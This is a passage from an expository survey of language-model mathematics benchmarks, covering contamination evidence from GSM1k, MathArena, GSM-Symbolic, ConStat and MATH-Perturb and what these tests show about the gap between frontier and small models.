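Models trained after that upload may have seen the questions, so a high GSM1k score is now weaker evidence that a model can solve new problems than it was in 2024. Even then the questions were not completely secret, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back a few extra problems so that someone could check later.

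Scale AI kept testing new models until it retired its GSM1k leaderboard in January 2025. When people extracted the answers from the models' responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 96.6%, ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 95.7% and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B with 95.6%. Mistral Large 2 scored 93.9%, up from 87.5% for the original Mistral Large. These scores have margins of error of 1.0 to 1.9 points, so by then the best models' GSM1k scores were too close to rank them reliably.

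## Competitions and open problems newer than the models

GSM1k was expensive to write, copied an older test's style, and became less useful once its problems went online. Mathematics competitions supply fresh problems every year, and their organizers don't write them to match a benchmark. If a model came out before a contest, the contest's questions can't have been in its training data, and its developer can't have picked the version that scored best on them. Developers can still train for a contest, because its style changes little from year to year and they have decades of past papers to train on.

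An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't have trained on contest problems published after its release, because the downloaded copy never changes. A developer can update a closed model after release, so testers have to run it soon after the contest.

The most widely used contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which strong American high-school students take each February. Each year has two exams of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never works. Old AIME problems are risky tests because models may have trained on them. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) removed every AIME problem that overlapped with a validation set or with DAPO, a public collection of mathematics problems for training models. This left only 6 of the 60 problems from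 2022 and 2023, and all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

### MathArena

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven sources. Four are contests with short final answers: AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and tournaments at Brown and Carnegie Mellon. Two are olympiads that require written proofs. The last is Project Euler, a website of problems that people solve by writing code.

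The researchers usually ran their tests within hours or days of a contest, which they consider too soon for a developer to have retrained a closed model on the problems. Their leaderboard flags any model released after the contest. Each model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average. A program checks the final answers, a language model checks them again, and people settle any disagreement. The researchers publish the cost of each run.

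The models in the next table all came out before February 2025. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, dates the two AIME exams to February 6 and 12, 2025. "High" and "medium" are settings for how long a model works on a problem.

| Model | Released | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 | Average cost per contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | 86.7% | 67.5% | $1.92 |
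| o1 (medium) | December 2024 | 81.7% | 48.3% | $24.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | January 2025 | 49.2% | 31.7% | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | January 2025 | 20.0% | 11.7% | $0.11 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 5.8% | $0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.3% | 1.7% | $0.26 |

The first four are reasoning models, trained to write a very long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by 70 points on problems neither could have seen, so leaked questions can't explain the difference. It also cost about 90 times as much to run. The two DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning they learned from solutions written by a larger model. The smaller one has only 1.5 billion parameters, yet it scored higher than GPT-4o on both contests.

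These results don't undermine GPT-4o's high score on GSM8K, because AIME problems are far harder than grade-school word problems. They also can't measure the 2024 capability gap between frontier and small models, because Balunovic and colleagues report no scores for Llama-2-7b, Mixtral or Phi-3-mini, and even a model that failed every AIME problem would trail GPT-4o by only 11.7 points.

A tester's settings can also distort the gap. MathArena at first limited models to 20 code runs per Project Euler problem. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the project's follow-up paper, increasing the limit to 200 raised the open model DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50%. Closed models gained less because they had been better at staying within the old limit.

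### Old contests against new ones

Balunovic and colleagues used the dates to look for contamination in AIME 2024, which many developers had been reporting as a benchmark. They compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests and used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, the top 1% of participants scored 84.4% on AIME 2025, so a model with that score should also match the top 1% on AIME 2024. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored nearly 60 points higher. On HMMT, a less well-known contest, the excess was much smaller.

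The researchers conclude that AIME 2024 is significantly contaminated for most leading models. They count selection by test score as contamination, as well as leaked questions. The evidence is strong for QwQ-32B-Preview but weaker for the rest. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the difference between its scores on two 30-problem contests has a standard error of up to 12 points, so an excess of 10 to 20 points could be chance. As with GSM1k, agreement among many models adds little evidence, because they all answered the same problems, and the 2024 problems may have suited language models better than people.

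Even if the whole excess is inflation, its size differed by no more than about ten points among most models, and the extreme case was a mid-sized open model. The comparison is therefore a good reason to distrust AIME 2024 scores, but little reason to think leaks produced the frontier models' lead.

### Near copies and small samples

A new contest can still contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with an AI research tool and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all number bases *b* greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b* those numerals stand for *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, and someone had asked on the question site Quora when the first divides the second. The solution is short:

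1. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the number *b* + 7 must divide 56.
2. Because *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 can only be 28 or 56.
3. The bases are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

A model that had seen the Quora question would have had an advantage. But recalling all eight near copies and solving nothing else would give a score of 27%, far below o1's 81.7%. GPT-4o scored less than half of that 27%, so having a similar problem online doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The researchers say the affected problems are mostly easy and don't change the overall results.

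The small number of problems is a more serious limitation. On AIME 2025, o1 gave 4 × 30 = 120 answers. Balunovic and colleagues treat these as independent trials, which gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.817 × 0.183 / 120) = 0.069,

or 6.9 points. This is a reasonable margin for how o1 would do if it took the same 30 problems again. *Beyond Benchmarks* checked the method by simulating repeated runs on fixed problems, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

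The margin for a different contest of equal difficulty is wider, because four attempts at one problem are less informative than one attempt at each of four problems. At the extreme, a model might solve some problems every time and others never. The repeats would then add nothing, and the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.817 × 0.183 / 30) = 0.138,

or 13.8 points. The right figure for o1 is somewhere between 6.9 and 13.8. Even with the wider margin, o1's lead over GPT-4o is at least 52 points. The 8.3-point lead of the 1.5-billion-parameter model over GPT-4o could be luck in which problems came up.

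### Small models on the contests of 2026

Frontier models now solve nearly every problem in final-answer contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, and concludes that these contests are mainly useful for testing smaller models. Large open-weight models have caught up on AIME. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* listed scores of 97.1% to 99.2% for three models with 501 to 975 billion parameters. AIME has 30 problems, so the highest and lowest of these scores differ by less than one problem.

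The small models' scores below are averages over 64 attempts per problem. They come from *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, by Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) at Zyphra, which developed one of the models. The last column shows scores on Apex Shortlist, 48 hard problems from 2025 contests. MathArena chose problems that at least one of four strong models had failed at least once in August 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Released | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Apex Shortlist |
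|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not published | April 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| ZAYA1-8B | 8.4 billion (0.76 active) | May 2026 | 89.1% | 71.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | early 2026 | 84.5% | 63.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4 billion | July 2025 | 79.0% | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8 billion (4 without embeddings) | by May 2026 | 50.3% | 32.1% | 6.1% |

Of the small models, only Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 clearly predates the 2026 contests. It trails GPT-5.5 by 18 points on AIME and 43 on HMMT. A year earlier, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which is more than three times its size, trailed o3-mini by 38 points on AIME and 36 on HMMT. The gap has shrunk by 20 points on AIME but has not shrunk on HMMT, where the change from 36 to 43 points is well within the uncertainty of two small contests.

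The AIME figure partly reflects a ceiling, because GPT-5.5 misses only about one problem in 30 and no frontier model can extend its lead much further. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model misses about six in 30. On Apex Shortlist, the same two models are 77 points apart. MathArena did not use any small model to choose those problems, so it didn't select them to make small models look weak.

GPT-5.5 is newer than all three tests and may have seen the problems. But leaks are unlikely to account for much of its AIME score, because *Beyond Benchmarks* also found "nearly perfect performance" from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, almost certainly too early to have trained on that month's AIME. Differences between the two groups of testers don't explain the pattern either. Washbourne and colleagues ran an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model under their own conditions, and it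 beat the 4-billion-parameter one by 11 points on AIME and 26 on HMMT.

### Proofs and research-level problems

A proof has to justify every step, so a lucky final answer earns little credit. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six proof problems each March. The best model released before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 problems. A panel of language models assigned those grades, and the researchers reviewed them.

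Open models lag further behind on proofs than on final answers. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest open model in that comparison, trails GPT-5.5 by 16 points on final-answer problems and by 38 on the USAMO. But Claude Opus 4.6, a closed frontier model, scored 47.0% on the proofs, below DeepSeek's 60.7%. The USAMO's six problems are also too few to rank models reliably. The paper gives no USAMO score for any model under 10 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how far small models trail on proofs.

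Weaker evidence suggests that open models have since improved. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, a blog post from a company that makes a coding agent, describes one run on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, earned 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. The post says that frontier models had already achieved perfect scores.

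Small models do have scores on research-level problems with short answers. For *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) commissioned new problems from mathematicians and students and kept them private. The 340 Challenge problems are at graduate or research level, while the 702 in Soohak-Mini range from high-school olympiads to early graduate work. The scores below count a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts is correct.

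| Model | Parameters | Soohak-Mini | Soohak Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | not published | 80.6% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 | not published | 81.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 70.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4 billion | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 35.8% | 2.9% |

The 4-billion-parameter model solves more than three-quarters as many Soohak-Mini problems as GPT-5, but only a fifth as many Challenge problems. Some of this gap comes from how Son and colleagues chose the problems. For about two-thirds of the Challenge set, they kept a problem only if several large open models, including the biggest Qwen3, had failed it, but they didn't require closed frontier models to fail. This filter lowers the open models' scores, and probably those of smaller models in the same family.

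Scores also depend on the limit on answer length. Son and colleagues normally allowed about 16,000 tokens. With about 82,000, the largest Qwen3 model's Challenge score rose from 15.0% to 22.4%, still half of Gemini-3-Pro's score under the normal settings.

Research problems also test knowledge. Contributors told Son and colleagues that frontier models were easier to stump when the relevant mathematics was missing from accessible papers or scattered across obscure ones. A larger model may do better partly because it has learned more of the literature, which is neither contamination nor skill at multi-step calculation. Soohak-Mini has a different weakness, because its contributors often reworked old contest problems, and a model may know the central trick even if it has never seen the question.

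### Problems with no published answer

Some mathematicians have tested models on questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave AI developers and amateurs a week to solve ten such problems. Howlett (2026) reported in *Scientific American* that the systems had only partial success (*AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

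OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof on October 26, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

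The models could not have recalled this proof from a published solution, because there was none. They could draw on decades of partial results and standard techniques, as a human mathematician would, but they still had to combine them into a new argument. The proof is much stronger evidence against recall than a high contest score, since even a new contest problem may closely resemble one already online.

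However, a single proof can't measure the capability gap. Nobody has reported giving a small model the same problem with the same computing power, and a list of solved open problems leaves out the failed attempts. A model capable of original proofs could also have memorized GSM8K. The proof also isn't direct evidence about GPT-4 in 2024, which was trained with an earlier generation of methods. GPT-4o, the closest relative of GPT-4 in MathArena's results, solved about one in nine of the new AIME problems.

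## Altered versions of published problems

New contest problems differ from older ones in many ways, so a low score on them may only mean that they are harder. Altering a published problem allows a closer comparison because most of the problem stays the same. If a model solves the published version but fails when the numbers are changed, it may have recalled the published answer. But it may also have made an arithmetic error, or the new version may be harder, so interpreting a drop in score depends on both its size and the kind of change made.

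### One problem, several versions

*Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a GSM8K problem as an example. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber. How many bolts does it take in total? The answer is 2 + 1 = 3.

To turn the problem into a template, a researcher replaces each detail that can vary with a variable:

- **Text:** a [garment] takes *n* bolts of [first color] fiber and half as much [second color] fiber; how many bolts is that?
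- **Condition:** *n* is even, so that the answer is a whole number.
- **Answer:** *n* + *n*/2.

A program can now produce as many versions as anyone wants. With *n* = 8, a coat takes 8 bolts of green and 4 of gold, or 12 in total. The steps are the same as before, but a model that has memorized the answer 3 gets this version wrong. Other changes to the same problem test for other weaknesses:

| Change | Robe example | What a drop could mean |
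|---|---|---|
| New names | a coat instead of a robe | dependence on the exact text |
| New numbers | 8 bolts instead of 2 | a recalled answer, or weak arithmetic |
| New wording | same facts, different sentences | dependence on the exact text |
| Extra clause | white fiber also comes in a lining | greater difficulty |
| Irrelevant clause | the tailor considers gold thread but rejects it | a habit of using every number |
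| Reversed question | the total is 3 bolts; how many are blue? | a narrowly learned method |

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 GSM8K test problems and generated 50 variants of each. They arranged the variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every problem, and tested 25 models on them. Each model has 50 scores to compare with its score on the originals.

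For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the 50 scores on the altered versions. Google's Gemma2-9B averaged 7.9 points lower on the variants than on the originals and Phi-3-mini 4.3 points lower, but GPT-4o averaged only 0.1 lower. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. If contamination explains the drops, GPT-4o's real lead over Phi-3-mini on these problems is the 14.2 points measured on the variants, rather than the 10.0 measured on the originals.

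They also changed the names and the numbers separately. Most models scored close to their original result when only the names changed, and lower when the numbers changed. A model that recalls answers would behave this way, since a new name leaves the old answer correct, but so would a model that is merely unreliable at arithmetic.

The drops are less certain than they might seem from 5,000 questions, because the original problems are in effect a 51st set, and scores vary a good deal from set to set. Phi-3-mini's original score is 4.3 points above the average of its 50 other scores, which is only 1.5 times their standard deviation of 2.9 points. Gemma2-9B's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average, and Phi-2's is 3.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead treated each original score as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 sets differed from it. For Phi-3-mini, that average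 has a standard error of 2.9/√50 = 0.4 points, so by their method the 4.3-point drop is about ten standard errors.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this test in 2025. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. But they reply that anyone who understands a problem should solve every renamed copy of it, so the spread in scores between sets is a sign of fragile reasoning. That is a fair point about reliability, but it isn't evidence that questions leaked. It also applies to GPT-4o, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

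Some rows of their results table also look like copying errors. Meta's Llama3-8B and its further-trained Instruct version differ by 20 points on GSM8K, yet the table gives both 74.6% on the variants. Gemma-7b and its Instruct version also share a variant score, which gives Gemma-7b the largest drop in the table, 24.4 points. A later test of Gemma-7b found a drop of 0.3 points.

### Twenty models tested again

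That later test comes from *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, which repeated the experiment on 20 of the original 25 models, all open-weight with at most 27 billion parameters. It left out the four OpenAI models because of cost and practicality, so nobody has checked GPT-4o's 0.1-point drop this way.

Their main objection is that 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. A model that can't work out how a discount applies will fail most variants of a discount problem, and those failures reveal little about how it does on other problems. Gemma2-27B solved either every variant or none for 56 of the 100 templates. The experiment therefore provides closer to 100 questions' worth of evidence than 5,000.

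The researchers allowed for this by giving each template its own level of difficulty. Their statistical model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*<sub>i</sub>,

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *u*<sub>i</sub> is the easiness of template *i*. A negative *b* means that the model does worse on variants than on the originals they came from. To find out how uncertain *b* was, they redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, always keeping a template's versions together.

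Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. After a correction for testing 20 models, only Phi-2's change remained significant, a drop of 20.3 points. Phi-3-mini dropped by 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 templates, a drop of that size in a single model is hard to distinguish from luck, so a lack of significance doesn't show that there was no drop. The agreement between models suggests that something other than luck lowered the scores but, as with GSM1k, the cause could be the questions rather than the models' training data.

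One such property is the size of the numbers. The re-evaluation found clearly larger numbers in the variants than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that the range of numbers did not grow significantly. The researchers measured each question's load as the sum of the logarithms of its whole numbers. When they added this load to their statistical model, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight language models, including Phi-3.5-mini.

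The larger numbers explain less than that count suggests, because an effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Phi-3.5-mini's odds of solving a variant were 0.33 times its odds of solving an original before the adjustment and 0.59 times after it, so about half of the effect remained on the statistical model's logarithmic scale. For Gemma-2b, another of the four, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. The larger numbers are a flaw in the test, but something else also lowered the scores.

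To help separate arithmetic from the choice of steps, the researchers also had the eight models write a short program for each problem and let a computer run it, so the models did no arithmetic themselves. Phi-2's score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its 63.0% on the originals. The researchers conclude that Phi-2 can set up the problems but is poor at arithmetic. This is convincing for the variants, but it doesn't explain why Phi-2 managed the arithmetic in the originals, where running a program raised its score by only 3 points. The originals had smaller numbers, but Phi-2's drop from the originals to the variants remained large after the adjustment for number size. Phi-2 may have seen some of the original calculations before.

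The drop also depended on the format of the solved examples in the prompt. In five of the eight models, it was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompts. Phi-3.5-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 0.2 when the examples were phrased slightly differently, mainly because its score on the original problems fell from 87% to 73%. The familiar phrasing may have helped it recall the originals, or the model may be sensitive to format.

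The dispute affects the capability gap by a few points. Phi-3-mini's score dropped by 4.3 points in one experiment and 1.3 in the other, while GPT-4o's drop was close to zero in the one experiment that included it. The gap between the two models therefore widens slightly on the altered problems or stays about the same.

### Adding a clause

Much larger differences appeared when Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems longer. One of their problems concerns a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that:

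1. **Original:** 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31.
2. **One added clause:** the price falls to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24.
3. **Two added clauses:** bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, so the call costs 24 × 0.75 = $18.

The table shows the average accuracy on each version of the problems. The results for Gemma2-27B, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-mini are for the models trained to follow instructions, and o1-preview is an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

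| Version | o1-preview | GPT-4o | Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | Phi-3-mini | GPT-4o's lead over Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 problems | 96.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| New names and numbers | 92.7% | 94.9% | 88.3% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 14.2 |
| One added clause | 95.4% | 93.9% | 80.7% | 68.1% | 63.4% | 30.5 |
| Two added clauses | 94.0% | 88.0% | 63.4% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 50.5 |
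| Irrelevant clause | 77.4% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 22.3% | 18.0% | 45.1 |

Adding two clauses to each problem increases GPT-4o's lead over Phi-3-mini from 14 points to 50. Contamination can't directly explain this increase, because the versions without the extra clauses also had new names and numbers. The longer problems are harder, and the smaller models' accuracy falls much more as a result.

Accuracy falls partly because longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. In the phone problem, two added clauses roughly double the number of calculations, from four to eight. If a model were equally reliable at every step, doubling the steps would square its accuracy. GPT-4o would fall from 94.9% to 90%, close to its actual 88.0%. Phi-3-mini would fall from 80.7% to 65%, but it scored only 37.5%. Either the added clauses require harder steps, such as applying a conditional discount, or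 small models become less reliable per step as problems get longer. The estimate is rough because other templates may gain more or fewer steps.

Extra training on similar problems didn't fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, built from templates that were not in the test. Its accuracy on one-clause problems rose slightly, but the gain didn't carry over to two-clause problems, where accuracy fell.

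### Adding an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer, and called this version GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

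Every model lost accuracy, including the frontier models. Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points below its GSM8K result, GPT-4o 32 points and o1-preview 17.5 points. Larger models in the same family did better, but not by much. The Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 15.7%, 22.3% and 30.0%.

The usual interpretation is that the models have learned to use every number in a word problem, because nearly every number in their training problems is needed. That would mean they learned a narrow method rather than memorized particular questions. Another test supports this interpretation. Before some questions, the researchers showed the model eight solved variants of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. Although these examples demonstrated the method, Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did no better than before. Some weaker models improved considerably, which suggests that the tendency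 to use every number is stronger in some models than in others.

Some of the clauses in GSM-NoOp are not clearly irrelevant, which weakens the test. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". At $9 and $3 each, the intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful person could also take the donation as an instruction to exclude those items. GSM-NoOp therefore measures sensitivity to misleading wording as well as errors in mathematics.

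Zhou and colleagues found a far smaller effect with milder distractions. Their test, MathCheck, takes 129 GSM8K problems and adds a reworded version, a version with irrelevant information and a reversed question for each. In the robe problem, the irrelevant information is about gold thread that the tailor decides not to use, and the question includes an instruction to disregard it. Such additions lowered GPT-4o's average by only 2.6 points. A frontier model can thus ignore an unused number if the text makes clear that it is irrelevant.

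MathCheck's scores for each version average four tasks, of which solving the problem is one and the other three involve judging problems or solutions. They are therefore not directly comparable with GSM8K scores, but they do show how each change affects the gap:

| Version | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Phi-3-mini | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8 | 86.3 | 68.5 | 62.8 | 25.3 |
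| Reworded | 90.4 | 85.6 | 66.6 | 61.5 | 23.8 |
| Irrelevant information | 90.8 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Reversed question | 88.6 | 80.3 | 60.0 | 56.4 | 28.6 |

Rewording slightly lowers the score of every model in the table and barely changes the gap between Phi-3-mini and GPT-4-Turbo. If Phi-3-mini depended on the exact text of leaked questions, rewording should have lowered its score more than GPT-4-Turbo's. The other two changes widen the gap by 3 or 4 points, which could be chance with 129 problems. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the new versions, though people checked them, and a model may do better on problems it has phrased itself.

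### ConStat's three comparisons

A model may score lower on an altered question because the altered version is harder. *ConStat* accounts for this by testing about 20 reference models on both a public test and a comparison test, then fitting a curve that predicts the public score from the comparison score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, and the curve predicts 37% on the public test. The model actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

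*ConStat* measures score inflation relative to other models, so it would not detect leaked questions that had raised every model's score equally. This limits its use for measuring contamination, but equal inflation would not distort the capability gap.

The method distinguishes three types of contamination. In syntax-specific contamination, a model's score does not carry over to reworded questions. In sample-specific contamination, it does not carry over to new questions of the same kind. In benchmark-specific contamination, it fails to carry over only to a different test of the same skill.

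GPT-4-Turbo reworded the GSM8K questions and wrote about 1,000 new ones. MathQA, an older collection of word problems, served as a separate test. None of the reference models showed syntax-specific contamination, so their scores did not depend heavily on the questions' exact wording. This does not rule out leaked questions, since models deliberately trained on reworded questions also passed the rewording test.

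Mistral-7b showed sample-specific contamination. It scored 39.0% on GSM8K, an estimated 8.3 points more than its results on the new questions would predict, with a lower confidence bound of 4.5 points. This is the section's best evidence that a particular small model's GSM8K score is inflated, because the method accounts for question difficulty and the result held after a correction for multiple tests. Leaked questions, reworded leaks and selection by test score could all produce it. Correcting the score would widen the gap between Mistral-7b and the frontier models if the frontier models' scores are less inflated.

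Phi-3-mini showed benchmark-specific contamination but no significant sample-specific contamination. Its GSM8K score of 76.7% was an estimated 16.3 points higher than its MathQA score would predict, with a lower bound of 6.3 points. For Phi-2, the estimated gap was 36.4 points. Taken at face value, Phi-3-mini's gap would mean that it had learned to answer questions like those in GSM8K and little else.

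The researchers are cautious about this result because the two tests have different formats. GSM8K lets a model write out its steps, while their version of MathQA is multiple-choice and requires an immediate answer, so a small model trained to reason in writing will do badly on it. The comparison also flagged several StableLM-2 models and OLMo-Instruct-7b, which scores only 11.8% on GSM8K. A result this common among small models is more likely to reflect the format than targeted training by one company. A fair comparison would let the models write out their work on both tests.

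### New numbers in competition problems

The altered problems discussed so far come from GSM8K, on which GPT-4o scores so close to perfect that little inflation could show. MATH leaves more room for inflation to show. In 2024, Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues (not the Srivastava who tested small models on sorting) created Functional MATH by turning MATH problems into templates with variable numbers. According to *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), models scored 58% to 80% lower, in relative terms, on these versions than on the originals. The best model tested was GPT-4.

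With drops this large, a model that scores 50% on MATH would score only 10% to 21% on the new versions, so its lead over any weaker model there could be at most 21 points. If recalled answers caused the drops, much of GPT-4's advantage on MATH would not reflect better mathematical ability. But new numbers can also make a competition problem harder, because problem writers often choose the original numbers so that an expression factors neatly.

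Huang and colleagues did not find drops of this size when they tried similar changes on other models. They took 279 of MATH's hardest problems and had 12 doctoral students write two altered versions of each, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that requires a different method. Both versions have a new answer and stay as close as possible to the original text. A second person checked every answer.

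| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9% | 41.9% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% |

On the simple version, GPT-4o's score falls 5.0 points and Phi-3.5-mini's rises 2.5, so the gap between them narrows from 40.9 points to 33.3. We would expect this if GPT-4o's original score were more inflated than Phi-3.5-mini's, and it goes against the pattern on GSM8K.

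But the evidence for that is weak. If we treat the four scores as independent, the 7.5-point narrowing has a standard error of about 5.5 points, though the true uncertainty is probably smaller because each pair of scores comes from closely related questions. The origin of the problems matters more. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers are allowed to train on, and 115 come from its test set. Altering the problems lowers GPT-4o's score by 7.9 points on the training problems but only 0.9 on the test problems. The gap between the models also narrows on the test problems, but almost entirely because Phi-3.5-mini scores 7 points higher on the altered versions, which leaked questions can't explain.

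The model MetaMath-13B depends strongly on known problems. It solves 32.3% of the original training problems, but 7.3% of their simple variants and 5.2% of the original test problems. No frontier model in the experiment comes close to this pattern.

### When the old method stops working

The hard changes test whether a model detects that a familiar method no longer applies. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random as presenters. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of those choices give three consecutive seats, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

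The altered version has the three present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must sit next to each other, and so must the second and third:

1. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices of three people.
2. The second presenter must sit between the other two, which gives 10 choices.
3. The two neighbors can present in either order, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 successful outcomes.
4. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

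Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered problem in half of 20 attempts. In about a third of its failures, it reduced the new condition to "three people in consecutive seats" and gave the original problem's answer, 1/12.

All the models did worse on the hard versions, but Huang and colleagues designed those to need more advanced mathematics, so the drop alone can't show memorization. The researchers also read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, and attributed 8 of o1-mini's errors (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to a memorized method or assumption. With so few solutions, these percentages are very rough. Among the answers that matched the original problem's answer, the researchers found only one case of verbatim recall, in which Gemma-2-9b repeated its response to the original problem.

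They also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped models solve some hard versions but misled them on others they had previously solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. Having seen the original therefore helps only if the model doesn't use its method where that method no longer works.

The hard versions narrow GPT-4o's lead over Phi-3.5-mini further, to 25.1 percentage points, mostly because both scores are lower. GPT-4o keeps 59% of its original score and Phi-3.5-mini keeps 55%, so GPT-4o still solves more than twice as many problems as Phi-3.5-mini. Llama-3.1-8B keeps only 27%, and o1-mini keeps 83%. Frontier models do use familiar methods on problems where they don't work, but the small models in this comparison are no better at avoiding this mistake.

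## Longer and chained problems

On GSM-Symbolic, two added clauses widened GPT-4o's lead over Phi-3-mini from 14 points to 50. Longer problems should widen a stronger model's lead in any case, because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Steps | Accuracy at 99% per step | Accuracy at 90% per step | Gap in points |
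|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| 4 | 96% | 66% | 30 |
| 8 | 92% | 43% | 49 |
| 16 | 85% | 19% | 67 |

To apply this roughly to real scores, suppose every GSM8K problem takes four steps. GPT-4's 92.0% then implies 97.9% reliability per step, Phi-3-mini's 82.5% implies 95.3%, and Llama-2-7b's 16.0% implies 63.2%. On eight-step problems, the three models would score 85%, 68% and 3%. GPT-4's lead over Phi-3-mini would grow from 9.5 points to about 17 without any leaked questions.

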